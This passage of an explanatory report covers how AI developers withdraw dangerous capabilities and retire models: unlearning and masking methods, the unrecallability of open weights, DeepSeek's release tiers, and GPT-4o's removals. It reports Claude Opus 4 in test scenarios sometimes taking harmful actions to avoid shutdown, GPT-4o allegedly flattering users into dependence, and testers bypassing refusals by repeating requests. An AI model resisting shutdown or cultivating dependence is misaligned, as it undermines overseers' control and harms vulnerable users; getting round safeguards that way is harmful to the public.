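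Masking resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens of biology to recover the knowledge of an ordinary model, while the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model altered with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, needed only 13 million. Some of the masked model's resistance may reflect its slightly weaker general performance.

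Shilov and colleagues call their results a proof of concept. Their models were too small for dangerous-knowledge tests such as WMDP, so they measured only how well the models predicted text. Biology also made up nearly 4% of the training data, probably far more than dangerous material would. The team expects that users could still put the missing knowledge in the prompt, as they can when data is filtered out before training.

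One advantage of masking over filtering is that a single training run produces both a full model and a restricted one. A developer could keep the full model for vetted biologists and delete the reserved weights from the public version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this to several subjects with a method, GRAM, that gives each subject its own removable module. In an experiment with five combinations of permitted subjects, filtering required five separate models, while GRAM covered all five with one somewhat larger model, using the same computing power as one ordinary training run.

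Another recent method works on *mixture-of-experts* models, a design that many large models already use. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, or *experts*. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes how to move hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove. Hazardous text updates only those experts, and the router can't send general text to them. The other experts get no further practice on hazardous text, so what they already know about it should fade. Because the method moves knowledge that a model already has, it could in principle help a developer that hadn't planned ahead.

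### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, usually spreads skills, but it can also leave one out. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed why with two small language models, one trained on English and Korean and the other on English alone.

The researchers first trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster, so its weights must have kept traces of Korean that its outputs no longer showed. They also trained a third model to copy the same outputs, starting from random weights. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model, because its starting weights contained no Korean and it learned none from the outputs it copied.

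A developer removing a capability won't have a perfect teacher like the English-only model, but it can use an unlearned model instead. This worked with three standard unlearning methods, including RMU, but less well when the unlearning had damaged the teacher's useful skills.

Training a fresh model this way can cost nearly as much as the original training. Lee and colleagues therefore tried damaging the unlearned model instead of starting from nothing. They changed each weight to

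(1 − α) × unlearned weight + αβ × random noise

and then trained the damaged model to recover the unlearned model's outputs. If α is 0, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, the model starts again from random weights. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 and a noise value of 0.2 give 0.2 + 0.012 = 0.212. A higher α generally removed more of the hidden capability but took longer to repair.

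At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it cost 60% to 80% as much as that retraining. For a model that cost $300 million to train, that would be $180 million to $240 million. However, the developer needs to label only about 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labeling all of it.

These results come from small models built for the experiment. On WMDP, with an existing model of about 2 billion parameters, the method again slowed relearning, but the MMLU score fell by nearly 5% on average and the trade-off was no better than with some rival methods. Lee and colleagues suspect this was because they repaired the model with too little text, equal to 0.015% of its original training data. The method is most attractive to a developer that already plans to distil a large model into a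 smaller, cheaper one, because unlearning the large model first would add little to the cost.

### Choosing between the methods

The figures below come from different models and tests, so they show only roughly how the methods compare.

| | Data filtering | Selective gradient masking | Unlearning, then distillation | Unlearning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When must the developer decide? | Before training | Before training for the subject; afterwards for the deletion | After training | After training |
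| Extra cost | Under 1% of training, plus a second model for authorised users | About 5–6% of training | 60–80% of retraining at the strongest setting | Small |
| Resistance to relearning | High: about 300 million tokens in the largest test | About the same as filtering in a small model | Close to filtering in small models; less certain in larger ones | Low |
| Loss of harmless skill | None measured in general knowledge; some in neighbouring subjects | Slight | Slight in small tests; nearly 5% on MMLU in the largest | Small on average; large in neighbouring subjects |
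| Can authorised users keep the capability? | Only with a second model or supplied documents | Yes, in the undeleted version | Yes, in the original model | Yes, in the original model |

For a developer that has to withdraw a capability after release, timing may be the most important row. Filtering can't change a model that already exists, so it helps only with the next one. With masking, the developer can release the full model and delete the reserved weights if the capability proves too dangerous, but it has to guess before training which subjects might cause trouble. Distillation works even if nobody foresaw the danger, but retraining a large model could take weeks, and the developer would have to restrict or suspend the old model until then.

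### Skills that don't come from particular texts

All of these methods depend on someone identifying the material that teaches the capability. That is feasible for virology, which has its own vocabulary and journals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Filtering is also poorly suited to removing tendencies. For example, filtering out toxic text has sometimes made models easier to push into bad behaviour. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a model may not need precise knowledge to be toxic, whereas it can't state a scientific fact it never learned.

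Much of hacking is general programming skill, so if a developer filtered published exploits and hacking tutorials out of the training data, the model would still learn how programs manage memory, how to find bugs and how to test whether code works. Mythos Preview became good at writing exploits without specific training for it. Persuasion is even harder to isolate, because a model can learn it from novels, speeches, advertisements and ordinary arguments. Rewarding a model for completing difficult tasks in post-training may also strengthen skills like these, even after the data has been filtered.

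Masking has the same difficulty. If the developer labels only exploits, the general weights can still learn most of the underlying skill from ordinary code. If it also labels debugging and code analysis, deleting the reserved weights will remove those skills too. Absorption could make this worse by drawing ordinary debugging into the weights to be deleted. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that removing a capability may necessarily harm others entangled with it, and hope only that routing will make the trade-off less severe.

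Lee and colleagues removed a model's ability to multiply and divide while leaving it able to add and subtract. They could easily label every multiplication problem, but nobody can label every piece of code from which a model could learn something useful to an attacker.

At best, filtering, masking or distillation produces a model like one that never saw the labelled material. If that model could work out how to write exploits from ordinary programming, the capability would still be there. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists this as an unsolved question and suggests studying how such behaviours emerge in simple settings. A developer could train a small model on data that contains no exploits and test whether it can write them. Success would be a clear warning, but a larger model might still develop the skill if the small one failed.

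## When the weights are already public

A developer can roll back, filter or suspend a model only while people depend on its servers to run it. After the developer publishes the weights, it can stop hosting the model or release a better one, but it can't take back the copies people have downloaded.

### Why nobody can recall the copies

A downloaded copy of a model contains everything the model learned, and free software for running it is easy to find. It works without an internet connection, so the developer can't update it, count its users or see what they ask. Tesla, by contrast, could change the software in two million cars because the cars stayed in contact with the company. An expiry date wouldn't help either, because if the developer's software stopped loading the weights after a certain day, users could load them with different software.

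Users can also alter their copies. The safety filters on a hosted service run on the developer's servers and don't come with the weights, as 刘 (2026) notes of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. Trained refusals do come with the weights, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that users can often undo that training easily. Users may not even need to undo it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, testers got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times.

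### LLaMA and Stable Diffusion 1.5

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. On 3 March someone posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server for Meta to shut down.

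Meta sent takedown requests to websites that were helping people get the weights. Within ten days of the leak, a programmer had published software for running LLaMA on an ordinary laptop, and a Stanford team had spent less than $600 training the smallest version to follow instructions. Stanford soon closed its public demo of the model, citing the cost and weak content filters, but left its training data and code online. In July Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Many Chinese developers initially built their own models on Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*.

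LLaMA was weak by current standards, but its leak exposed a flaw in Meta's plan to limit the release by choosing who received the weights. A single careless or dishonest recipient was enough to make them public.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 generates images from written descriptions. The company Runway published the model's weights in October 2022, and users could disable the accompanying filter for sexual images by editing the code. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that the public image collection that supplied the model's training data contained over a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse. They recommended that websites stop distributing versions of the model that lacked added safety measures.

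In late August 2024, Runway deleted the model from its page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, without explaining why publicly. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working until their developers pointed them to another copy. Other users had re-uploaded the same files to Hugging Face under a nearly identical name. The model can generate child sexual abuse material and still circulates widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*.

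The original licence gave users permanent rights to copy and share the model, so they were allowed to repost the files. It prohibited them from using the model to harm children. It also required them to make reasonable efforts to use the latest version, but Runway had no way of knowing who complied.

### What can still be done

Hosting sites can take the files down. This works best in the first hours after release, when few people have copies. Later, it still stops casual users who don't have a copy yet and programs that download the model automatically, but it doesn't stop anyone who already has the file or can get it from someone who does. A popular model also has thousands of modified versions under other names, which hosting sites would have to find too.

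Changing the licence mostly affects companies that worry about being sued. A developer can attach stricter terms to its next model, but it usually can't cancel rights it has already granted. Apache 2.0, a common licence for open models, expressly makes its permission irrevocable. According to AI Under Heaven's *MiniMax Just Locked Out the West*, the Shanghai company MiniMax published the weights of its video generator MiniMax-H3 in August 2026 under a licence that barred their use in the United States, the European Union, the UK and South Korea. Organisations there could apply for permission or use the model through an API. A law-abiding company would probably do one or the other, but a criminal could download the weights anyway.

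Cloud providers can refuse to host a dangerous model and close the accounts of customers who misuse it. These measures matter because the largest open models need more computing power than most people own. They would affect many big businesses, which mostly buy from American AI companies or use the major American clouds, according to Free Press Journal's *DeepSeek AI Faces Global Trust Concerns Over China's Censorship & Information Controls*, but these businesses are unlikely attackers. Cloud providers can't stop someone who has their own servers, rents them from a less careful company or uses a model small enough for a desktop computer.

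App-store removals and workplace bans affect only people who use the developer's app. The same article reports that Australia, Taiwan and Italy have barred DeepSeek's app from government systems. These bans keep officials from sending data to DeepSeek but don't affect copies of the weights.

A safer replacement reaches users who want the newest version. DeepSeek commissioned an assessment of V4 Pro from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, which found the August 2026 version substantially safer than the April one, according to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026). Concordia also warned that technically skilled users could get around the improved safeguards. Those users could also keep using the April version. Even users with no harmful intent may refuse to switch if the replacement is less capable. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the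 training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, and many users stayed with 1.5, complaining that the new version drew people badly.

Repairing a flaw in a system at risk stops attackers from exploiting it, whichever model they use. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, alerted organisations to flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Such warnings help organisations that install repairs quickly, but not hospitals with equipment too old to update or small firms with no security staff. Repairs also can't prevent harms that don't exploit a flaw, such as someone using a home computer to make abusive images from a child's photograph.

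### What withdrawing a closed model buys

Open models also limit what a developer can achieve by withdrawing a model whose weights it has kept private. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, calculated that the best open models since January had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. Its measure combines results from many tests.

AISI reported in July that two Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking.

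Suppose attackers can get an equally capable open model *L* months after the closed one comes out. If the developer withdraws the closed model after *t* months, it keeps the capability from them for at most

*L* − *t*

months, or not at all if *t* is larger than *L*.

| Closed model withdrawn after | Time gained if *L* = 4 months | Time gained if *L* = 7 months | Time gained if *L* = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
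| 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 11 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 4 months | 9 months |
| 6 months | None | 1 month | 6 months |

If a comparable open model appears four months after a closed model's release, withdrawing the closed model at three months would gain only about four weeks. It would gain even less if another company already offered a similar closed model with weak safeguards. In the marginal-risk calculation, the share of harm that would happen anyway rises sharply when the open model appears.

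A few weeks can still be useful. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get the same capability without safeguards. This is a reason to keep the model available to vetted security teams in the meantime.

The open substitute may also be cheaper. AISI estimates that one long run against its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could buy about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro didn't get as far in the 32-step attack, though, and extra attempts won't help much if it keeps getting stuck at the same step.

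### Why the average lag can mislead

A developer that withdraws a model because it can write exploits needs to know when open models will be able to write them equally well. The average lag across skills is a poor guide. Suppose open models are two months behind in mathematics, three in writing, three in ordinary programming and eight in writing exploits. Withdrawing the closed model three months after its release would keep its exploit-writing ability from attackers for five more months, although the average lag of four months would suggest only one.

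Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shows how uneven the gap between open and closed models can be. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July 2026 and described the tests in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It completed a simulated attack on a network, but when given 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser, it never ran code of its own choosing. The leading closed models, with their safeguards switched off, did so on an average of 20 of the 41, according to TechInformed.

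The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. A model that learns from another's answers may pick up little about tasks the other model refuses. Moonshot has denied that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The time open models take to follow an advance also varies. On a test called WeirdML, they took more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*. The first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, followed OpenAI's o1-preview after only four months, though it didn't fully catch up. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It also says its results apply only to hacking, so they give no estimate for biology.

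The lag could grow. In November the United States began restricting Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. A person familiar with Moonshot told reporters that losing all such access could lengthen the time between its major releases from about six months to more than a year, VOA reports. Chinese developers are also withholding more. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of recent models, and Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, according to Ding and Anderson. China has proposed export controls that could restrict its most advanced models but would exempt API access, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says*.

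### DeepSeek's conditions for withholding a model

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. It still intends to release open weights but has set conditions under which it would withhold them. The policy covers four risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI (程, 2026, *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*).

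For each risk, DeepSeek's testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the danger enough. They assess a downloadable release separately from a hosted service, because a filter on DeepSeek's servers protects only the service. 刘 says that every model intended for download is tested without such filters, while IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* mentions this test only for the middle of the policy's three tiers.

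The tiers compare the new model with existing ones in each risk area:

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the applicable risk assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models | DeepSeek compares the remaining risk with its red lines, applies strict safeguards, tests the model without server filters, considers a staged release and gets its ethics committee's approval |
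| L3 | At least equal to the leading models | No release unless the comparison finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and DeepSeek records it internally |

At L2, DeepSeek prioritises safeguards that still work after download, which would favour filtering the training data over adding server filters. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it may delay the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

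The exception for L3 models gives DeepSeek a lot of discretion, because the company decides how large the safety margin has to be and keeps the record of it. The ethics committee must also approve these releases, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. But the committee's seven or more members come from DeepSeek's own teams, and it has to invite outside experts only when it thinks they are necessary. DeepSeek does promise to publish a summary of the test results and its reasons for each release, which outsiders could check.

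Another weakness is that L1 depends on what other companies have published. If a competitor releases the weights of a more dangerous model, DeepSeek's next model could be rated L1 instead of L2 without being any safer. DeepSeek partly accounts for this by recording a model's contribution to cumulative risk as well as the risk it adds on its own. Jailbreak scores with a moving baseline have the same problem.

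DeepSeek says it will follow research and press reports about its models after their release, and will accept complaints. If it learned of a serious problem this way, it could change its hosted service or its next model, but not the copies already downloaded.

### Open release and staged release

The case for open release is strong for most models. Most researchers who tested unlearning, including Li and colleagues and Deeb and Roger, worked on open models because they needed to change the weights. AISI also uses open weights in some of its safety research. Users can run an open model privately, adapt it to their work and rely on it without worrying that the supplier will alter or retire it. DeepSeek adds that outsiders can check how an open model behaves, and that open alternatives reduce dependence on any single supplier.

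This independence matters to governments as well as businesses. At a conference in New Delhi in December, Anthropic's Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar said that part of what countries mean by AI sovereignty is confidence that nobody will switch off access, according to PTI's *Anthropic defends AI access curbs, flags risks of misuse*. A hospital that runs its own copy can keep using it even if the developer goes bankrupt or a foreign government orders the hosted service to close. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025) argues that publishing models is essential to American technological leadership and security.

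In a staged release, the developer first offers the model as a hosted service, gives outside testers time to examine it and warns organisations at risk. It publishes the weights only if these steps reveal nothing too serious. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, which gave the British and American institutes a few days for their tests. The institutes found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, but Moonshot published the weights anyway. Eleven days is probably too short to repair a serious problem, and testing can't prevent a bad release unless the developer has decided beforehand which results would make it withhold the weights.

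Staged release delays independent research and lets the developer choose who gets early access. It also does little good if a rival has already published an equally capable model. It helps most when a model is well ahead of every open model in a dangerous area. The developer of such a model should wait even if the evidence of danger is uncertain, because it can still publish the weights a few months later if it was too cautious but can't undo publishing them too early.

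## Retiring a model that people depend on

People who run their own copy of an open model can keep it for as long as they like. Developers often retire a hosted model within two years of its release, usually for ordinary reasons such as freeing computing power for newer models, and its customers then have to switch to another. A safety withdrawal disrupts the same customers but gives them much less time to prepare.

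### The steps of a planned retirement

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-5 from its API follows the usual pattern. On 11 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut the model down on 11 December. When it sets a shutdown date, it emails affected customers and names a replacement, which for GPT-5 is now GPT-6.1 Sol. It advises customers to run typical requests through both models and compare the answers, speed and cost before they switch. On the shutdown date, the old model stops accepting requests, and the developer has to decide what to do with its weights.

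Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Companies that host or build on other companies' models may give less. The hosting platform DigitalOcean gives 14 days. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026) gave users of the Copilot coding assistant 25 days to stop using GPT-4.1, although OpenAI kept the model in its API for months afterwards.

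| Service | Notice before access ends |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's API, generally available models | At least 6 months |
| OpenAI's API, specialised variants and image models | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI's API, preview models | As little as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's API, publicly released models | At least 60 days |
| DigitalOcean | 14 days |
| GitHub Copilot, for GPT-4.1 in 2026 | 25 days |

In 2025, Anthropic gave more than six months' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 3, but for every retirement it has announced since December 2025 it has given 60 to 62 days. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for the last GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models in its API, which it is due to retire on 14 January 2027. A developer on the OpenAI community forum complained that this was less than the required notice.

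None of these periods is guaranteed in an emergency. OpenAI reserves the right to retire a model faster for safety or compliance reasons. Its rollback of a GPT-4o update in April 2025 took about a day.

### What breaks

Software that still calls a retired model stops working. The automation service Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would return errors after that date. ChatGPT instead continues old conversations on a newer model. Nothing fails visibly, but the answers come from a model the user didn't choose.

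Switching to the replacement doesn't always solve the problem. Developers tune their instructions to how one model behaves, including the length and format of its answers, and a model that is better on average may behave differently. On OpenAI's forum, one developer worried that losing an image model would change the look of a game, and another wanted to keep two speech models because people knew their voices. When OpenAI retires a model, companies also lose any versions of it they have trained. Those versions will be harder to replace because OpenAI is closing its self-serve training platform to new jobs on 6 January 2027, eight days before the GPT-4o shutdown.

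In medicine and law, someone may have to approve the new model before anyone can use it. Suppose a hospital tested a model on 3,000 patient records and found no dangerous errors, which puts the error rate below about 0.1% by the rule of three. That result doesn't apply to the replacement, so the hospital would have to repeat the test. If its doctors can check 50 of the new model's summaries each working day, this takes twelve weeks. Six months' notice is enough, but 60 days is not. A law firm that had measured how often a model missed relevant documents would also have to measure again.

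When a model is retired, researchers lose the ability to repeat experiments that used it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) used GPT-4o mini to classify tens of thousands of social media posts about the retirement of GPT-4o. OpenAI is due to shut down GPT-4o mini in January 2027, and other researchers will then be unable to rerun the classification through the standard API. Saved outputs help a little (one forum user was looking for old GPT-3.5 outputs in October 2026), but they can't show how the model would have answered a new question.

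### Fallbacks and contracts

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 for all its customers, three days after its release. The law firm Steptoe concluded that companies should not let anything critical depend on a single model, and should consider continuity when they choose a supplier. Because the order restricted access by foreign nationals, Steptoe added that global firms might one day have to decide which staff may use which tools by citizenship instead of role.

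A fallback is useful only if the customer has tested it beforehand. The hospital would need to spend its twelve weeks on the second model while the first still works, and again whenever either supplier retires a model. The right fallback depends on the threat. For an ordinary retirement, another cloud provider may be enough, because Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models. Switching providers would not help if a government restricted the model itself, and a rival's newest model might not help either if the government were worried about an ability that both models had. An older model, a downloaded open one or trained staff would be safer choices for the most important work.

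Contracts can cover some of the remaining risk. A customer could ask for a minimum notice period, a definition of the safety problems that would shorten it, and a refund if access ends early. It could also ask for temporary access after the shutdown, since OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for retired models. But no contract can oblige a supplier to defy a government order or keep a dangerous model running, so in an emergency the customer may be compensated but still lose access.

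### The two removals of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model for paying subscribers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, assured them of ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT-4o on February 13* (2026).

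In September, after restoring GPT-4o, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another model mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Many users valued GPT-4o most for these conversations.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had earlier restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred its warmth. OpenAI said it had since improved the personality of its newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users. It may also understate demand among people who could choose the model, if OpenAI counted free users, who could not.

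OpenAI gave ordinary subscribers 15 days' notice that it was retiring GPT-4o. Business and education customers got 64 days' notice for GPT-4o inside their own customised chatbots, where they could keep it until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained that OpenAI had broken its promise of plenty of notice. The complaint about notice was reasonable, because GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 21 months and 15 days is about what OpenAI gives developers for its shortest-lived preview models.

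### What users said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 13% described GPT-4o as part of the writer's work or routine, and 27% described an emotional bond. One user, who had named the companion Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) found similar grief among Japanese users, one of whom had cried all morning.

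Lai also found that 28% of posts mentioning a loss of choice used the language of rights, such as consent or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of other posts. Posts about lost choice were not significantly more likely to express grief. This is a correlation, but it suggests that the way OpenAI removed the model caused some of the anger.

Wu's study is much larger, with 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative. Of those that made a demand, 46% included a call for OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, 42% a call for access to the model, and only 1% a call for compensation or another specific remedy. Checks on the accuracy of the classification are incomplete. Both studies cover only people who felt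 strongly enough to post under the hashtag, from 381 accounts in Lai's study and 6,270 in Wu's.

Many users said the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by running three OpenAI models through 14 scripted conversations, five times each, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5-mini scored almost the same for empathy, 8.73 and 8.83 out of 10. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at recognising a crisis (9.20 against 8.41) but slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.28 against 9.70), and it scored two points lower on advice in the panic attack conversation.

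The researchers used their own automated product for the scoring, and ten scripted messages can't reproduce a relationship that developed over months. GPT-5-mini also wasn't the model that most ChatGPT users had moved to. The results are still a warning to any service for distressed people that newer models may be safer in one respect and less safe in another.

### When attachment is part of the problem

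The attachment that led users to defend GPT-4o is also central to the lawsuits against OpenAI. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes their allegations that GPT-4o flattered him and cultivated a psychological dependence. By June 2026, at least 18 related suits were part of a coordinated proceeding in California, and the state of Florida had also sued, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Some complaints allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch before Google.

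More suits followed. Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) reports that a man with bipolar disorder says GPT-4o fed a delusion that led to a suicide attempt. The allegations in these cases are unproven. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let one family's suit proceed alongside a related state case. The ruling did not decide whether the model had caused the deaths. OpenAI says it trains its models to direct people who express an intent to harm themselves to real-world help.

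OpenAI had reason to worry about dependence. In a 2025 statement on ChatGPT's safety, it listed a reduction in "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Wu reports that in November 2025 a member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and hoped it would die soon. Yet the users who relied on the model most had the strongest reason to fight its removal, and in August they had succeeded within days. Keeman and Keeman cite one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement, even without intending to, because people defend what comforts them.

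The delay may have had serious consequences. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy, died on 12 February 2026, a day before GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Her parents allege that the model helped her stop her medication, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. If the August removal had been final, Wan would presumably have used a newer model, but nobody can know whether its advice would have been better.

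Protest is therefore poor evidence that a model should stay, but a sudden removal can also hurt people. Willison noted in August 2025 that ChatGPT ought to be more careful with life advice, but that losing such advice without warning could still be hard on someone who relied on it. A developer could first close the model to new users, then add stronger crisis safeguards for existing users and help them save their conversations before a fixed end date. Lai suggests archives, optional access to the old model, and ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one. But if the evidence of harm is strong, the developer shouldn't keep the model running for months to ease the transition.

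OpenAI's 15 days' notice to subscribers was hard to justify, whether or not safety was the reason for retiring GPT-4o. The announcement gave no safety reason, so OpenAI could have offered subscribers the longer notice it gave businesses. If it did consider the model dangerous, it should have said so and explained why other companies could keep building on it through the API for another eleven months.

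Other developers should expect the same conflict. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a mock funeral that users held in San Francisco for Claude 3 Sonnet, shortly before GPT-4o's first removal. Setting an end date is probably easiest when a model is released, before anyone has become attached to it.

### Keeping or deleting the weights

OpenAI was able to restore GPT-4o in August 2025 because it still had the weights. An independent developer asked in *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a post on OpenAI's forum, whether the company would preserve or delete the weights after the final retirement. OpenAI didn't mention the weights in its retirement announcement.

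Storing a model costs very little. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Running the model for the public is much more expensive, because it needs specialised chips on standby even when few people use it.

Keeping a model's weights lets researchers study why it behaved as it did and lets auditors check the developer's account of an incident. For example, OpenAI updated the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o during 2025, but the newest fixed version in the API dates from November 2024, according to Wu, so outsiders can't test the model that many of the plaintiffs describe. If OpenAI still has the 2025 ChatGPT versions, an expert working for a court could run them on the original conversations and see how often they gave similar answers. Stored weights also let a developer restore a model if the finding against it turns out to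 be wrong.

Deleting every copy of a model prevents anyone from stealing it from the developer. It also prevents the developer from bringing it back under commercial pressure or by mistake, as Microsoft did with Tay. A thief would gain little from GPT-4o, because open models overtook it long ago, but a model that writes exploits better than any open one could be very valuable to an attacker. Even for such a model, the advantage of deletion shrinks as open models catch up, while researchers lose the model permanently.

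A middle course is to encrypt the weights and store them offline, with the key split so that at least two people are needed to unlock them. The developer would also have to keep software that can run the model, and check occasionally that the model still runs. This seems better than deletion for most retired models. Deletion makes more sense when a model is exceptionally dangerous and the developer can't protect it, or when a court or agency orders the deletion.

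Some #keep4o users asked OpenAI to publish GPT-4o's weights as a third option. Those users could then have kept the model forever, but OpenAI could no longer have added safeguards to it or withdrawn it.

### Anthropic's promise to preserve weights

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* gives four reasons. Some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and the other two reasons concern the models themselves.

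One concern is how models behave when they face replacement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when the scenario suggested that Anthropic might take it offline. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when it had no ethical options, it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid being shut down. Anthropic is trying to train this behaviour out of its models, and hopes that retiring them more gently will also give them less reason to behave this way.

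The final reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is *model welfare*, the possibility that a model has experiences or preferences that matter morally. The company therefore interviews each model before retirement, records any preferences it expresses about future models, and keeps the transcript with the weights. Anthropic doesn't promise to act on the answers. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who would miss it. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page. The company acknowledges that the interview setting can bias a model's answers.

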